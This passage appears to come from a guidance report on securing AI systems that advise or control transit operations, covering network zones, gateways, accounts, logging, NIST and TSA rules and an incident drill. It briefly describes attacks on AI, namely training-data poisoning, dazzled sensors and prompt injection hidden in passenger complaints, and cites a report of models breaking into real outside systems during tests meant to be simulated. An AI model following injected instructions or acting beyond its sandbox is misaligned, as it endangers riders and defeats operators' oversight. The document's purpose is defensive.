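CLC/TS 50701, a specification from the European standards body CENELEC, applies these ideas to railways. The current edition, CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2023), fits security work into the process railways already use to manage safety and reliability. The draft of its planned successor, the international standard IEC 63452, is IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), which covers main lines, metros, trams, trolleybuses and fully automated systems. It was still a draft in September 2026, and its listing gives 15 February 2027 as the planned European publication date. Until then, an agency can cite CLC/TS 50701 in its contracts and ask suppliers how they will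 move to the new standard. American agencies can also start from the five security zones APTA recommends.

Engineers are testing the IEC draft on a driverless monorail in Santiago de los Caballeros, in the Dominican Republic. Jorge Aldegunde of the assurance company DNV, a member of the drafting group, argues in an interview that a cyberattack would cause far more severe disruption on a fully automated line than on a line with drivers (Sherwood-Hale, 2026, *Sam Sherwood-Hale spoke to Jorge Aldegunde, Global Head of Railway Services*). This is an expert's judgement, but it fits the time budgets for human override, since an unattended train has no driver to notice that something is wrong.

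*Zoning and Conduits for Railways* (Klarer and Schlehuber, 2022) explains how to draw the zones. Staff first list the equipment and its connections, assess the main risks, and group the equipment into zones with a target level for each. They then check the design against specific threats, add countermeasures, and get everyone responsible to approve the result. For a railway already in service, the paper suggests a simpler start, in which the agency puts ordinary IT on one side of a buffer network, called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), and all OT on the other, with no direct communication from IT to OT.

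An AI server should normally have its own network zone, even when it works closely with other software. Engineers can then list everything that enters or leaves the zone and compare the list with the system's entry in the AI inventory.

### From a trackside sensor to the model and back

Suppose a sensor measures the current in a switch motor 200 times a second, and the switch takes five seconds to move. A trackside unit collects the 1,000 readings and sends them to a data store inside the OT network. Software there reduces them to a few figures, such as the peak current and the time taken, and sends these to the DMZ. A model on the enterprise network or in the supplier's cloud retrieves the figures and forecasts that the motor will fail within a month. A maintenance planner reads the forecast, compares it with the inspection records and sends a technician.

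CISA and its partners prefer designs like this, in which the OT network pushes out only the summaries the model needs and the AI has no persistent access to the network. Sending only summaries also reduces the data an attacker could steal. But summaries may omit details that engineers need when the model misses a failure, so the agency should keep the full readings inside the OT network for a while.

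NCSC recommends that OT systems start every connection themselves, so that the network accepts no connections from outside. Replies still travel back along these outbound connections and could carry an attack. A data diode removes the return path in hardware, for example with an optical link that has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The sender then can't learn whether a message arrived, so each record needs a serial number that lets the receiver detect missing records.

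### Three network designs

The main choice is how the AI's output gets back to the railway.

| Design | How the output returns | What an attacker who controls the model could do | Highest authority level it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | A person reads the advice and acts on it in a separate system | Give false advice, hide warnings and copy the data sent to the model | Recommend |
| Brokered | A gateway passes only listed commands | Give false advice, and send any listed command at the worst moment | Act alone within limits |
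| Inside the control zone | The AI sends commands to nearby controllers | Send false commands to any equipment in the zone that accepts them | Act alone within limits, if a gateway would be too slow |

In the one-way design, an attacker could send the planner a false report that a worn switch is healthy, but couldn't move the switch. The protection depends on the planner having other evidence, such as inspection records that the AI can't alter, and on nobody adding a return path for convenience. A dispatcher who has to retype 40 recommendations a shift will reasonably ask for a button that sends them, which would require such a path.

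The brokered design provides the return path and restricts what can use it. For the dispatch tool that holds trains, it could work like this:

1. The AI asks a gateway in the DMZ to hold train 12 for 45 seconds.
2. The gateway checks that this AI may send hold commands, that 45 seconds is within the permitted range, and that the request is recent and not a copy of an old one.
3. If the authority level requires approval, the gateway waits for a dispatcher to agree.
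4. A computer inside the OT network collects the request and passes it to the conventional controller, which applies its own limits.

The gateway should accept only fixed fields, such as a train number and a duration, because free text and files can hide other content. It should reject and record everything else.

An attacker who controls the model can't open a power breaker if the list has no such command. But the attacker can use the listed commands in ways that probably wouldn't result from model error alone. Limits of 60 seconds per hold and two minutes per train per trip would still let the attacker hold all 20 trains on a line at once during rush hour. The tool therefore also needs a limit for the whole line, such as a maximum of three trains held at once. This limit belongs on the OT side, because someone who broke into the gateway could remove any limit stored there. NCSC warns that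 the broker's security is critical and that the broker needs regular updates and modern authentication.

Some AI has to run inside the control zone because sending data outside it would take too long. For example, a platform camera system that must deliver a braking request within two seconds shouldn't depend on a distant server. This placement is risky because equipment inside a zone often doesn't check who sent a message. Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). An attacker who controls an AI server in the traction-power zone might therefore imitate the control centre and restore power to a track where a crew is working, even if the AI's own software has no command for breakers. In a signalling zone, by contrast, the interlocking would still reject an unsafe route.

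Engineers can reduce this danger by dividing the zone further, a practice called microsegmentation. CISA's zero-trust guide describes permissions for individual data points in a controller. The power-trimming software could read the voltage and the trains' positions and write a single value, the requested reduction, with no access to the breakers. For a camera system whose only command is to stop trains, engineers could replace the network link with a plain electrical contact. The system would close the contact to request a stop and could send no other message through it.

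A bus operator whose dispatch software runs in a supplier's cloud has much less equipment to protect, but a list of permitted commands is still useful. The list might allow the software to assign drivers and notify passengers but not to delete bookings.

An agency has to test the isolation whichever design it chooses. CISA warns in its zero-trust guide that people can bridge an air gap (a complete physical separation between networks) and misconfigure the settings that keep networks apart. NCSC adds that an unsecured radio link may be missing from the network diagram. In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests that were supposed to be simulated, because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

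Before the AI goes live, and after every firewall change, engineers should try to reach the internet and each forbidden zone from the AI server. They should aim at a test device in each zone, because scanning old equipment can knock it offline.

### Attacks aimed at the AI

CISA and its partners name several attacks that work only on AI, but describe them briefly and give no transit examples. Attackers can also use older methods, such as stealing a supplier's password, so the controls below supplement ordinary security.

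| Risk | Transit example | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Someone deletes the failure records for one type of switch motor, and the model learns that its warning signs are normal | Few people can change the data, and the agency keeps a protected copy |
| Manipulated input | Someone dazzles a platform camera or falsifies a voltage reading | A different kind of sensor checks the reading, and conventional limits apply |
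| Prompt injection | A passenger's complaint contains hidden instructions for the LLM that summarises complaints | The LLM has no connection for sending commands |
| Dependence on a supplier's cloud | An attack on the supplier disables dispatch advice at several agencies at once | Local fallback |

Poisoning can be hard to detect because the attacker may act months before the model malfunctions. Retesting each new version on a fixed set of difficult cases should reveal a general decline in performance, but it may miss a model that fails only on one type of motor, unless the test set includes that motor. The agency should therefore record where each batch of training data came from and who changed it, so that it can remove a suspect batch and retrain the model.

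A manipulated input can cause a model to give a wrong output even when the model is working as its developers intended. A second camera beside the first offers limited protection, since the same light could dazzle both. Radar or a pressure-sensitive mat is more likely to give a reading that conflicts with the affected camera's. If the sensor readings conflict, or the picture goes blank, trains should slow down until someone has checked the platform.

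Hidden instructions can arrive in emails, repair notes and suppliers' manuals as well as passengers' messages. Filters catch some of them, but an attacker can keep rewording the text until something gets through. It is safer to assume that the LLM will sometimes follow the hidden instructions and to limit what it can do then. For example, the LLM could turn a complaint into a station name and a fault code chosen from fixed lists, and a separate program could open the repair ticket. The attacker might still cause a pointless repair visit, but couldn't hold a train. An attacker could also get the LLM to disclose confidential data, so CISA and its partners recommend inspecting the LLM's prompts and outputs and tracking what data leaves the network.

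A service that depends on the cloud can stop even without an attack. NCSC advises organisations to ask whether the failure of a business system could shut down an OT process, and whether staff have a tested way to continue by hand. Tools from different suppliers may also run in the same cloud and fail together, so the agency should ask where each one runs.

ATLAS, a catalogue from the research organisation MITRE, lists more techniques for attacking AI systems. CISA and its partners recommend that security teams use it alongside the catalogue many already use for ordinary cyberattacks.

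### Accounts and zero trust

An attacker with a valid account may not need to deceive the AI. CISA's zero-trust guide describes intruders who steal passwords from an organisation's IT network and use them to enter its OT network, which works when the two networks share accounts. CISA published the guide on 29 April 2026 with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State.

Under zero trust, systems check each request against the identity and permissions of the person or computer making it, and being on the right network is not enough to get access. Designers assume an intruder is already inside. The guide is written mainly for federal agencies and is voluntary for transit operators. It advises organisations to keep IT and OT accounts in separate systems with no direct trust between them. An AI tool that works on both networks therefore needs a different account on each.

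An AI system should have its own account, which no person or other program uses. If a dispatch tool used a dispatcher's login, it would gain all of that dispatcher's permissions, and the records would show that the dispatcher had held trains when the software had done so. When a person approves a command, the system should record both the AI that proposed it and the person who approved it.

The AI system's account should have only the permissions its approved functions need, a principle known as least privilege. It should never be able to change the AI's limits, install a new model or edit the logs. A tool that both displays information and sends commands could have two accounts, so that a controller can disable the commands and keep the display.

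The AI can't confirm a login with a code on a phone as staff do, so it needs another proof of identity, such as a digital certificate stored on its server. If the certificate expires, the gateway should refuse the AI's commands and leave the railway to its conventional controls. The override must not depend on a certificate or a password, and the CISA guide calls emergency access "non-negotiable".

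Suppliers' engineers need tighter control than the agency's staff because they connect from outside. The guide strongly recommends a jump host, a well-protected computer in the DMZ through which all remote users must connect. It can require a second proof of identity, record the whole session and close the connection when the maintenance window ends.

### What old signalling equipment can't support

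Much OT predates these measures, and the zero-trust guide says that applying the usual IT methods everywhere is neither reasonable nor feasible. The guide covers OT in general, but signalling equipment that is 20 or 30 years old probably has the same limitations. The agency should check each product's limitations with its supplier.

| Measure | Why old equipment may not support it | What CISA suggests instead |
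|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts and a second proof of identity | Its designers provided only a shared login, or none | Check identity at the jump host, and control physical access |
| Signed or encrypted messages | Its protocols have neither, and adding them could delay urgent messages | Put a gateway in front that protects messages outside the controller |
| Security software on the device | The processor is too weak, the operating system is too old, or the warranty forbids it | Monitor the network traffic passively |
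| Active scanning for weaknesses | A scan can crash the device | Listen to normal traffic to identify equipment |
| Frequent security updates | Updates need downtime and testing | Isolate the device and monitor it more closely until the next maintenance window |
| Detailed logs | The device records very little | Record its traffic from the network |

These substitutes protect the network around a device but don't strengthen the device itself, so anyone who gets past the gateway can still send it commands. NCSC regards network controls around obsolete products as temporary and recommends a timetable for replacing the products. Replacement will be slow for signalling because a new interlocking is a major project with its own safety approval.

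NCSC also says that organisations should treat obsolete products as untrusted and shouldn't use them to enforce security. An interlocking that has kept trains apart for 30 years checks whether a route is safe, but it may have no way to check who requested the route. A request from a hijacked AI could therefore pass as an ordinary request from ATS. A modern gateway in front of the interlocking has to check whether the AI is allowed to request the route before the interlocking checks whether the route is safe.

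### Logs for an accident investigation

After an accident, investigators need to reconstruct what information the AI had, what it did and how staff responded. CISA and its partners recommend logging all of an AI system's operating data, such as timestamps, inputs and outputs. They also want the logs to identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. A useful record would contain more, as in the following example for the dispatch tool.

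| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 08:14:07, from the clock that the signalling system also uses |
| AI identity and model version | Dispatch tool, version 4.2 |
| Inputs | Train positions at 08:14:05; smoke alarm at the next station |
| Output | Hold train 12 for 45 seconds |
| What the screen showed | The proposal and the smoke alarm |
| Human response | Dispatcher approved at 08:14:19 |
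| Gateway and safety limit | Both accepted the command |
| Result | Train held from 08:14:21 to 08:15:06 |

The shared clock matters because the order of events can show who was responsible. If the AI server's clock ran 15 seconds fast, an approved command could appear to have gone out before the dispatcher agreed to it. The record of the screen matters too, since a dispatcher can't fairly be blamed for ignoring a warning the display left out.

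CISA and its partners don't say how long to keep the logs. In 2016, the NTSB published its report on the January 2015 L'Enfant Plaza smoke accident, and lawsuits can take longer than investigations. Three years would be a reasonable minimum for records of decisions, unless the law requires longer. After an accident, the agency should suspend all deletion until investigators and lawyers agree that it can resume.

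A dispatch tool's records are cheap to store. If the tool makes 200 proposals a day and each record takes 10 kilobytes, three years of records fill about 2 gigabytes. Eight platform cameras, each producing 4 megabits a second, fill about 350 gigabytes a day, or roughly 10 terabytes in 30 days. The agency could keep all video for 30 days and keep two minutes from every camera around each alert for three years, which takes about half a gigabyte per alert. Saving only the video around alerts would lose the most important failures, when someone was on the track and the system raised no alarm. Staff therefore need an easy way to preserve video after any incident or near miss.

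The agency should also keep each version of the model for as long as any log refers to it, so that investigators can run it again on the same inputs. If the model runs in a supplier's cloud, the contract must require the supplier to do this. An LLM may give a different answer the second time, so a rerun can't replace a record of the original output.

Logs should leave the OT network through a one-way connection to a separate store, where neither the AI's account nor the supplier's can alter them. An intruder who takes over the AI server can then falsify new entries but can't erase earlier ones. The gateway and the signalling system should keep their own logs so that investigators can compare them with any false entries.

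The same records can help catch an attack in progress. CISA's zero-trust guide points out that OT networks change little from day to day, which makes unusual behaviour easier to detect. One method it describes is to define valid behaviour in advance and raise an alarm at anything else. This suits AI with a short list of commands. If the dispatch tool may only hold trains, a single attempt to reach a power breaker should trigger an immediate alarm. The alarm should go to the controller on duty as well as the security team, because the controller can suspend the AI within seconds.

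## Fitting AI into the operational-technology cybersecurity programme

An agency with a working cybersecurity programme already lists its equipment, reviews its suppliers, watches its networks and practises responding to incidents. An AI system needs all of this too, so the agency can usually extend each activity instead of setting up a separate programme. A separate programme would create gaps. If one team kept the list of servers and another kept the list of models, neither might notice that a server due for replacement runs the dispatch tool.

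A security programme can help show that nobody has tampered with a model, but not that the model gives good advice. The engineers and safety staff who tested the system remain responsible for its accuracy and drift.

### NIST's transit profile

The natural starting point in the United States is the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), NIST's voluntary list of security outcomes. Version 2.0 has 106 outcomes under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each outcome is a result, such as a current inventory of hardware, and the organisation decides how to achieve it. A "community profile" ranks the outcomes for one sector.

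NIST developed its transit profile, published in August 2026, through working sessions with transit agencies, federal departments and industry bodies. The 15 agencies ranged from New York's MTA to Prairie Hills Transit, the rural operator whose dispatch software can resolve late trips by itself. NIST released preliminary findings for public comment before completing the profile, which has three focus areas:

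1. Secure and manage critical assets: protect equipment and data, and keep the service safe and running.
2. Collaborate with partners and suppliers: agree on roles, manage supplier risks, and plan together for disruptions.
3. Continuously improve the organisation and workforce: train staff, learn from incidents, and evaluate new technology such as AI.

Every outcome has a priority in each of the three areas. "Elevated" outcomes are the most critical and should usually come first, while "Supporting" outcomes are important but less urgent. Half of the 106 outcomes are Elevated in at least one area, but only four are Elevated in all three: understanding the agency's mission, training staff in specialised roles, carrying out the incident response plan, and carrying out the recovery plan.

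These priorities reflect the judgement of the participants and NIST's experts, and NIST encourages agencies to adapt them to their own risks. Nobody has measured whether agencies that follow the profile have fewer incidents.

The profile covers buses, metros, light rail, commuter rail and booked services. It leaves out national passenger and freight rail, as well as automated driving systems, a term that usually means self-driving road vehicles. An agency testing a driverless bus therefore needs other guidance for the vehicle, but can still use the profile for the depot network and dispatch software. The profile seems to cover automatic trains, because it discusses train control security at length. A commuter railway that runs on a freight company's tracks will need to coordinate with the owner separately.

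### What the profile contains on AI

NIST lists AI among the challenges of securing transit. It warns of wider data collection, new dependence on cloud services, and reliance on suppliers to provide and manage models. The detailed tables mention AI in three places:

- Security policy should cover emerging technologies such as AI, and also address tools that are unauthorised or immature.
- When an agency ranks its suppliers, it should consider what would happen if the AI service became unavailable, how sensitive its data is, how much access the supplier has, and whether the AI's output could influence safety decisions. It should also look for AI inside larger purchases, such as vehicles and fare systems.
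- People who buy, configure, develop, operate or rely on AI should receive training for their role. The examples include predictive maintenance, traction-power monitoring, bus charging and scheduling.

The supplier entry is the most useful because it can change an agency's existing ranking of its suppliers. An agency that ranks them by spending might place a small firm that provides dispatch advice for $50,000 a year far below its bus supplier. The same firm could rank near the top once the agency considers its remote access and influence on train movements.

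The tables for Identify, Detect, Respond and Recover don't mention AI. Their general outcomes still apply, but agencies have to work out for themselves how to recognise and restore a compromised model.

Some of the priorities also need adjusting for AI. Finding the root cause of an incident and preserving its data are rated only Supporting in all three areas, but an agency should treat both as Elevated for any AI that influences operations. Staff may reasonably wipe and reinstall an office computer with a familiar virus, but wiping a dispatch model's server could destroy the only evidence of whether an intruder or a bad update caused the problem. The agency should also raise maps of authorised data flows from Supporting to Elevated, because untrustworthy inputs make a model's outputs untrustworthy.

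### Adding AI to each function

The table below uses the CSF's outcome codes. NIST itself recommends the AI additions for policy, suppliers and training. The other additions and the evidence are suggestions that extend the general outcomes to AI.

| Function and outcome | Existing activity | What AI adds | Evidence an assessor would ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern (GV.PO-01) | Security policy | Rules for approved and unauthorised AI tools | The policy, and a recent request that staff refused or changed |
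| Govern (GV.SC-04) | Ranking of suppliers | Effect of losing the AI, its access, and its influence on safety decisions | The ranking, with a reason for each AI supplier's position |
| Identify (ID.AM-02) | Software inventory | A link to the AI inventory, and the model version | One server, chosen at random, that matches its entry |
| Identify (ID.RA-07) | Risk review of changes | Retraining, new data sources and wider permissions count as changes | The record of the last model update, with the safety department's decision |
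| Protect (PR.AA-05) | Control of access rights | A separate account for each AI system | The account's actual permissions beside the list of approved commands |
| Protect (PR.AT-02) | Training for specialised roles | How data, models and updates can go wrong | Results from an exercise as well as attendance records |
| Detect (DE.CM-01, DE.AE-02) | Monitoring of networks and unusual events | Alarms for unapproved commands and unexpected changes in the model's input | A test alarm, and the time it took to reach the controller |
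| Respond (RS.MA-01) | Incident response plan | A procedure for bad output with an unknown cause | The report from the last drill, and proof that staff fixed the problems |
| Respond (RS.AN-03, RS.AN-07) | Investigation and preservation of evidence | The model, its inputs and its outputs | One past decision that staff can reconstruct from the records |
| Recover (RC.RP-03) | Checks on backups before use | A trusted copy of the model, its settings and its training data | A timed test in which staff restored the model and checked its answers |

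An assessor should check how an activity works in practice as well as how it is documented. For example, an agency may have a policy that the dispatch tool can only hold trains, while the tool's account still has permission to change routes because an engineer needed it during installation. An assessor who read the policy would miss this problem unless they also checked the account's permissions.

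One change can affect several rows. If a supplier moves a model from the agency's server to the cloud, the agency has to update the inventory, reconsider the supplier's rank, review the new connection and change the recovery plan. A single change request sent to everyone responsible is safer than four separate forms.

### Two NIST profiles still in development

NIST is also developing guidance that focuses on AI instead of transit. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) is a preliminary draft for organisations of any kind. It uses the same six functions as the transit profile, so an agency can compare the two profiles outcome by outcome. Its three focus areas are securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI.

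A transit agency could have work to do in all three areas. It would need to secure a dispatch model, and it might use AI to sort through security alarms. Even at an agency with no AI of its own, an attacker could phone a controller, impersonate a manager with a cloned voice and ask the controller to restore power. The defence is an ordinary rule requiring the controller to call back on a known number and follow the normal procedure for confirming that the track is clear.

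The comment period for the draft ended on 30 January 2026, and the reference list in NIST's August transit profile still labels it a preliminary draft. Agencies can use the draft as a source of questions, but shouldn't make suppliers comply with wording that may change. Megas and colleagues also mention a planned set of AI "overlays" for NIST's catalogue of security controls. These could be easier to apply, because the transit profile already links its Elevated outcomes to controls in that catalogue.

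The other planned document is a profile for AI in critical infrastructure, which Sheh and Stanley's *Concept Note* (2026) announced in April. It will build on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which covers trustworthiness more broadly than security. The planned subjects include predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation, rigorous testing, widely dispersed equipment and old systems. The profile is also meant to help operators explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. It could therefore address whether an AI system works well enough when nobody is attacking it, which a security programme does not cover.

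An agency can use the transit profile now, without waiting for either document. As NIST completes AI-specific items, the agency can add them to the same register.

### Joining safety and security analysis

Transit agencies often analyse accidents and attacks separately. Safety staff carry out a hazard analysis to find out how a system could hurt someone, while security staff carry out a threat and vulnerability assessment to find out who might attack it and how. In its March 2026 white paper for safety and security professionals, APTA describes disagreement over which of these should include cyberattacks. A panel of agency staff and contractors concluded that both should, with the threat assessment covering the attacker and the hazard analysis covering the physical result.

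The white paper doesn't mention AI, but its approach suits AI well. For example, AI software might be able to restore traction power while a crew is on the track. Security staff might conclude that an intruder could get in through the supplier's remote connection, and add a stronger login. Safety staff might conclude that a false command could kill someone, and require a controller's approval. The two teams would need to work together to notice that an intruder could also falsify the on-screen information the controller relies on when giving that approval.

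APTA recommends connecting the two analyses through the list of safety-related elements that an agency draws up when it certifies a new system. Staff ask whether someone could hack each element. Cybersecurity staff need to review any device that communicates with other devices, which would include practically every AI system in operations. Where practical, APTA prefers safeguards that nobody can hack. In the power example, the crew leader could padlock the isolating switch and keep the key, so that no message over the network could restore the power.

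APTA also suggests a cybersecurity committee of senior managers from engineering, operations, safety and security to review projects that affect OT. An existing change control board could do this. In either case, the cybersecurity coordinator, who handles incidents and is the main contact for federal security officials, should take part from design until the system enters service.

APTA's separate OT maturity framework can help an agency judge whether it is ready to fit AI into its security programme. The framework has six levels, starting with Level 0 for agencies that are just launching an OT security programme. Because a Level 0 agency has little of a programme in place, it would be sensible to let AI only inform or recommend until the agency has a reliable inventory, separate accounts and a tested response plan. This link between maturity and AI authority is a judgement, not an APTA rule.

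### Federal rules for higher-risk rail operators

NIST's profiles and APTA's recommendations are voluntary, but the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) imposes binding requirements on some rail operators through security directives. It can issue these without public comment if it decides that transportation security requires immediate action. TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity Under OMB Review* (2026), a notice published on 1 September, describes two series of these directives that apply to passenger rail.

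| | Reporting directive (SD 1582-21-01 series) | Mitigation directive (SD 1580/82-2022-01 series) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Higher-risk passenger railways and rail transit systems | Higher-risk freight railways, and other freight and passenger railways that TSA designates |
| People | A cybersecurity coordinator and at least one alternate | – |
| Plans | An up-to-date incident response plan | An implementation plan that TSA approves, and an assessment plan |
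| Reports | Incidents, to CISA within 72 hours of identifying them | Results of security assessments, to TSA every year |

TSA's *Enhancing Public Transportation and Passenger Railroad Cybersecurity* (2024) applies the reporting directive to operators listed in a federal regulation and to any other passenger railway TSA designates. The directive therefore doesn't cover agencies that run only buses. TSA regularly renews and revises the directives, so agencies need to check the current text. In January 2026, it added a rule that a coordinator who isn't a US citizen must belong to a trusted-traveller scheme such as Global Entry or another programme with a comparable security check.

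The mitigation directive has more effect on how an agency connects AI. According to APTA, its implementation plan covers access control, network segmentation, monitoring and security updates. TSA may ask for the asset inventory, firewall rules, network diagrams and samples of traffic between IT and OT. A new AI gateway changes most of these records, so the agency should update them before the gateway goes live. If the approved plan no longer describes the network accurately, the agency should raise this with TSA instead of waiting for the annual report.

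TSA expects 67 operators to spend a total of 22,167 hours a year, an average of about 330 hours each, providing information under the directives and related voluntary circulars. The total includes the paperwork but not the work of improving security.

TSA wants to replace this approach with a permanent rule. It published a proposal in November 2024 but hadn't finalised it by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). The proposal would cover about 293 operators, including 34 public transit agencies and passenger railways. Their programmes would have three parts:

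- a yearly evaluation that compares the whole organisation's security with a target profile aligned with NIST's CSF
- an implementation plan that names the people responsible and describes the protective measures
- an assessment plan, with annual reports and independent assessors.

Operators would also have to report incidents to CISA within 24 hours instead of 72. TSA estimates that the rule would cost $2.14 billion over ten years for all the operators covered, including pipelines and freight railways. The Congressional Research Service notes that the current administration's drive to reduce regulation could delay the rule or change its scope.

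CISA's own reporting rule, which is not yet final, would require about 316,000 organisations across the economy to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Operators that already send an equivalent report to another regulator might not have to report twice. An agency that uses the NIST profile now and practises reporting within 24 hours will have done much of the work for either rule, whichever version becomes law.

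### Whether an AI system is a critical cyber system

Under the mitigation directive, operators identify their own critical cyber systems, which then need the required protections. TSA can disagree with an operator's list and ask how the operator made it, according to Industrial Cyber's *TSA renews cybersecurity requirements to reduce threats posed to railroad operations, facilities*, a report on an earlier renewal. The duties in TSA's September 2026 notice don't mention AI, so an agency should classify an AI system the way it classifies any other software.

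A practical test is whether someone could disrupt the service by taking over, corrupting or disabling the system. The directive's definition takes priority, and the agency should ask TSA about unclear cases.

| AI system | Possible result of an attack | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Software that trims traction power | Slow trains throughout the rush hour | Critical |
| Platform cameras that can stop trains | Repeated stops, or no alarm when someone falls | Critical |
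| Dispatch tool that sends commands after approval | Harmful holds that look reasonable to a busy dispatcher | Critical |
| Dispatch adviser with no connection for commands | Bad advice, or none | Critical if staff can't run the normal service without it |
| Maintenance forecasts that staff use alongside fixed inspections | Wasted inspections | Probably not critical |
| Maintenance forecasts that can withdraw trains automatically | Too few trains for the morning service | Critical |
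| LLM that summarises passengers' complaints | Late or misleading summaries | Not critical |

The two maintenance entries could be the same product with different settings, so the agency should review the classification whenever it changes the AI's authority or starts to rely on it more.

An AI system can be critical even if it only gives advice. If dispatchers have followed a tool's advice for three years and can no longer manage a major disruption without it, an attacker could cause long delays by switching it off. But an agency that labels every AI tool critical will spend money protecting an office chatbot that it needs for old signalling equipment. The agency should record why it labelled each tool critical or not, both for TSA and for whoever next reviews the list.

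An AI system that isn't critical itself may still give attackers a way into one that is. If a complaint summariser shares a server or an account with a dispatch tool, the agency should separate them or protect both to the standard the dispatch tool requires.

### When dispatch advice goes wrong

Suppose that at 17:10 a dispatch tool starts proposing to hold trains that have a clear track ahead. The tool sends commands only after the dispatcher approves them, but the dispatcher has already approved two of these holds. The supplier installed a new model the night before, which suggests a fault, but someone logged in to a contractor's account from an unfamiliar address at 16:50, which suggests an attack. Outdated train-position data could also produce the same advice.

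Staff should remove the tool from control before trying to establish whether it is broken or under attack, because they need to remove it in either case. They can do this in a way that preserves the evidence.

| Time | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 17:12 | Dispatcher | Suspends the tool and checks that the conventional timers have released both trains |
| 17:15 | Control-centre supervisor | Phones the cybersecurity coordinator, the tool's sponsor and the chief safety officer; asks the power and signalling staff about other unusual events |
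| 17:20 | Dispatcher | Radios several drivers to compare their positions with the display |
| 17:25 | Network engineer | Blocks the AI server's connections and disables its account, the contractor's account and the supplier's remote access |
| 17:40 | Sponsor | Phones the supplier, asks whether other customers have the same problem, and tells it to preserve its records |
| 18:30 | Coordinator | Calls in outside investigators if the agency's own staff can't examine the server |

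The radio check at 17:20 shows how far the problem may extend. If the positions drivers report match the display, dispatchers can carry on with conventional train supervision and the fallback timetable they have practised. If they don't match, the false data may come from a system the dispatchers also depend on. Dispatchers should then hold trains at platforms where safe, and have signalling staff check the field equipment before service continues. The interlocking and ATP should still keep trains apart, but staff need to confirm that nobody has tampered with them either.

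The engineer isolates the AI server but leaves it switched on, because turning it off would erase its memory, which may hold traces of an intruder. Before blocking a connection, the engineer also has to check which other systems use it. Cutting off a shared data store could blank the dispatchers' normal display, which would be a much larger problem than one limited to the AI's advice.

Staff should use phones or radios for the first calls, since an intruder may be reading the agency's email. The agency should tell passengers about delays and alternative routes straight away, but it shouldn't announce a cyberattack or rule one out until it has evidence.

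The investigators will need the model and its decision logs, as well as the login and network records. They should work on copies and record who made each one and when. They can run the previous version of the model on the same inputs. If the previous version gives sensible advice, the update is the likely cause. If both versions give the same bad advice, the investigators should look more closely at the data.

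#### When reports fall due

The 72-hour deadline for reporting to CISA begins when the operator identifies a cybersecurity incident, which is hard to date if nobody knows whether an attack has taken place. An agency can avoid disputes over the start time by counting from the first symptom.

| Report | Status | Deadline, counting from 17:10 on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call to TSA's operations centre | Voluntary, within 12 hours | Wednesday, 05:10 |
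| Report to CISA under TSA's proposed rule | Not final in June 2026; would be 24 hours | Wednesday, 17:10 |
| Report to CISA under the current reporting directive | Binding on the operators it covers, 72 hours | Friday, 17:10 |

TSA recommends the phone call for potential as well as actual significant incidents, so staff don't need proof of an attack. The response plan should still set a deadline for deciding whether to treat an unexplained failure as a suspected incident. Four hours would be reasonable in this case, which gives the coordinator until 21:10. The unfamiliar login would justify deciding sooner. In its first report, the agency can list the cause as unknown and correct this later.

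If anyone is injured, separate safety-reporting rules with much shorter deadlines may apply. The plan should list all the phone numbers and deadlines on one page, and name a person to make each call at night or on holidays.

#### Restoring the tool

Suppose investigators are looking into an unfamiliar login when the supplier finds that its new model misread a change in the train numbers. The software fault doesn't rule out an intruder, so the agency can go back to the old version only once investigators have also explained the login.

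After a break-in, restoring the previous day's backup might bring back a compromised model, because the intruder could have altered the training data weeks earlier. NIST advises checking backups for signs of compromise before using them. For a model, this check should include rerunning the agency's fixed set of difficult cases. The agency should also replace any passwords and certificates the intruder could have copied.

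If investigators never find the cause, the agency shouldn't restore the tool's old authority level just because it has worked normally for a week. The agency could rebuild the server from trusted copies, repeat shadow running, and then use the tool only for advice, with no connection for sending commands. If dispatchers have managed well without the tool, the agency could also decide not to bring it back.

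This scenario would make a useful annual drill. NIST recommends practising incident response plans with suppliers at least once a year. An earlier version of TSA's directives required operators to test at least two objectives of their plan every year, according to Passenger Transport's *TSA Renews Cybersecurity Requirements for Passenger, Freight Railroad Carriers*. One exercise could test both isolating the AI server and preserving evidence. Its organisers shouldn't tell participants whether the cause is a fault or an attack.

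### Money, staff and old equipment

Many agencies will struggle to do all of this. Transit generally depends on public subsidies, and NIST points out that security competes with other needs and that even approved funding can take a long time to arrive. AI adds a recurring cost. A grant may pay for a new system but not for the person who checks its account, tests its backup and reviews its supplier every year.

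If these tasks take 40 hours a year for each AI system, an agency with 12 systems would need 480 hours, more than a quarter of one person's working time. If only three of the systems can send commands, the agency could spend 40 hours on each of those and five on each of the others, or 165 hours in total. The figures are illustrative, but they show why an agency should base the amount of review on what each AI system can do instead of reviewing them all equally.

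Large agencies have specialists, but their systems are complex and spread over a whole region. In small agencies, the same person may handle several jobs and depend heavily on suppliers, although IT and operations staff can often coordinate more quickly. NIST suggests that small agencies share information with their neighbours, use simple lists of permitted network traffic, or hire a company to monitor their systems. A monitoring company is itself a supplier with network access, so it belongs in the supplier ranking. APTA points to free help, including CISA's scanning services and a federal self-assessment tool for small and medium-sized transit agencies.

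Old equipment is harder to secure because more money can't always fix the problem quickly. Manufacturers often certify signalling and train control as a complete package, so a new security measure could affect the certification even if it works as intended. NIST advises security and safety engineers to jointly document that a change doesn't interfere with the certified system, and to limit penetration tests of such equipment to methods the supplier has approved. For some old devices, a locked cabinet with an alarm may be the main protection available.

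These costs belong in the business case for any AI that sends commands to old equipment. A dispatch tool might look affordable until the agency adds a gateway, network monitoring and an engineering study to protect the interlocking's certification. If the agency can't pay for those, it can limit the tool to giving advice.

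## What the law requires

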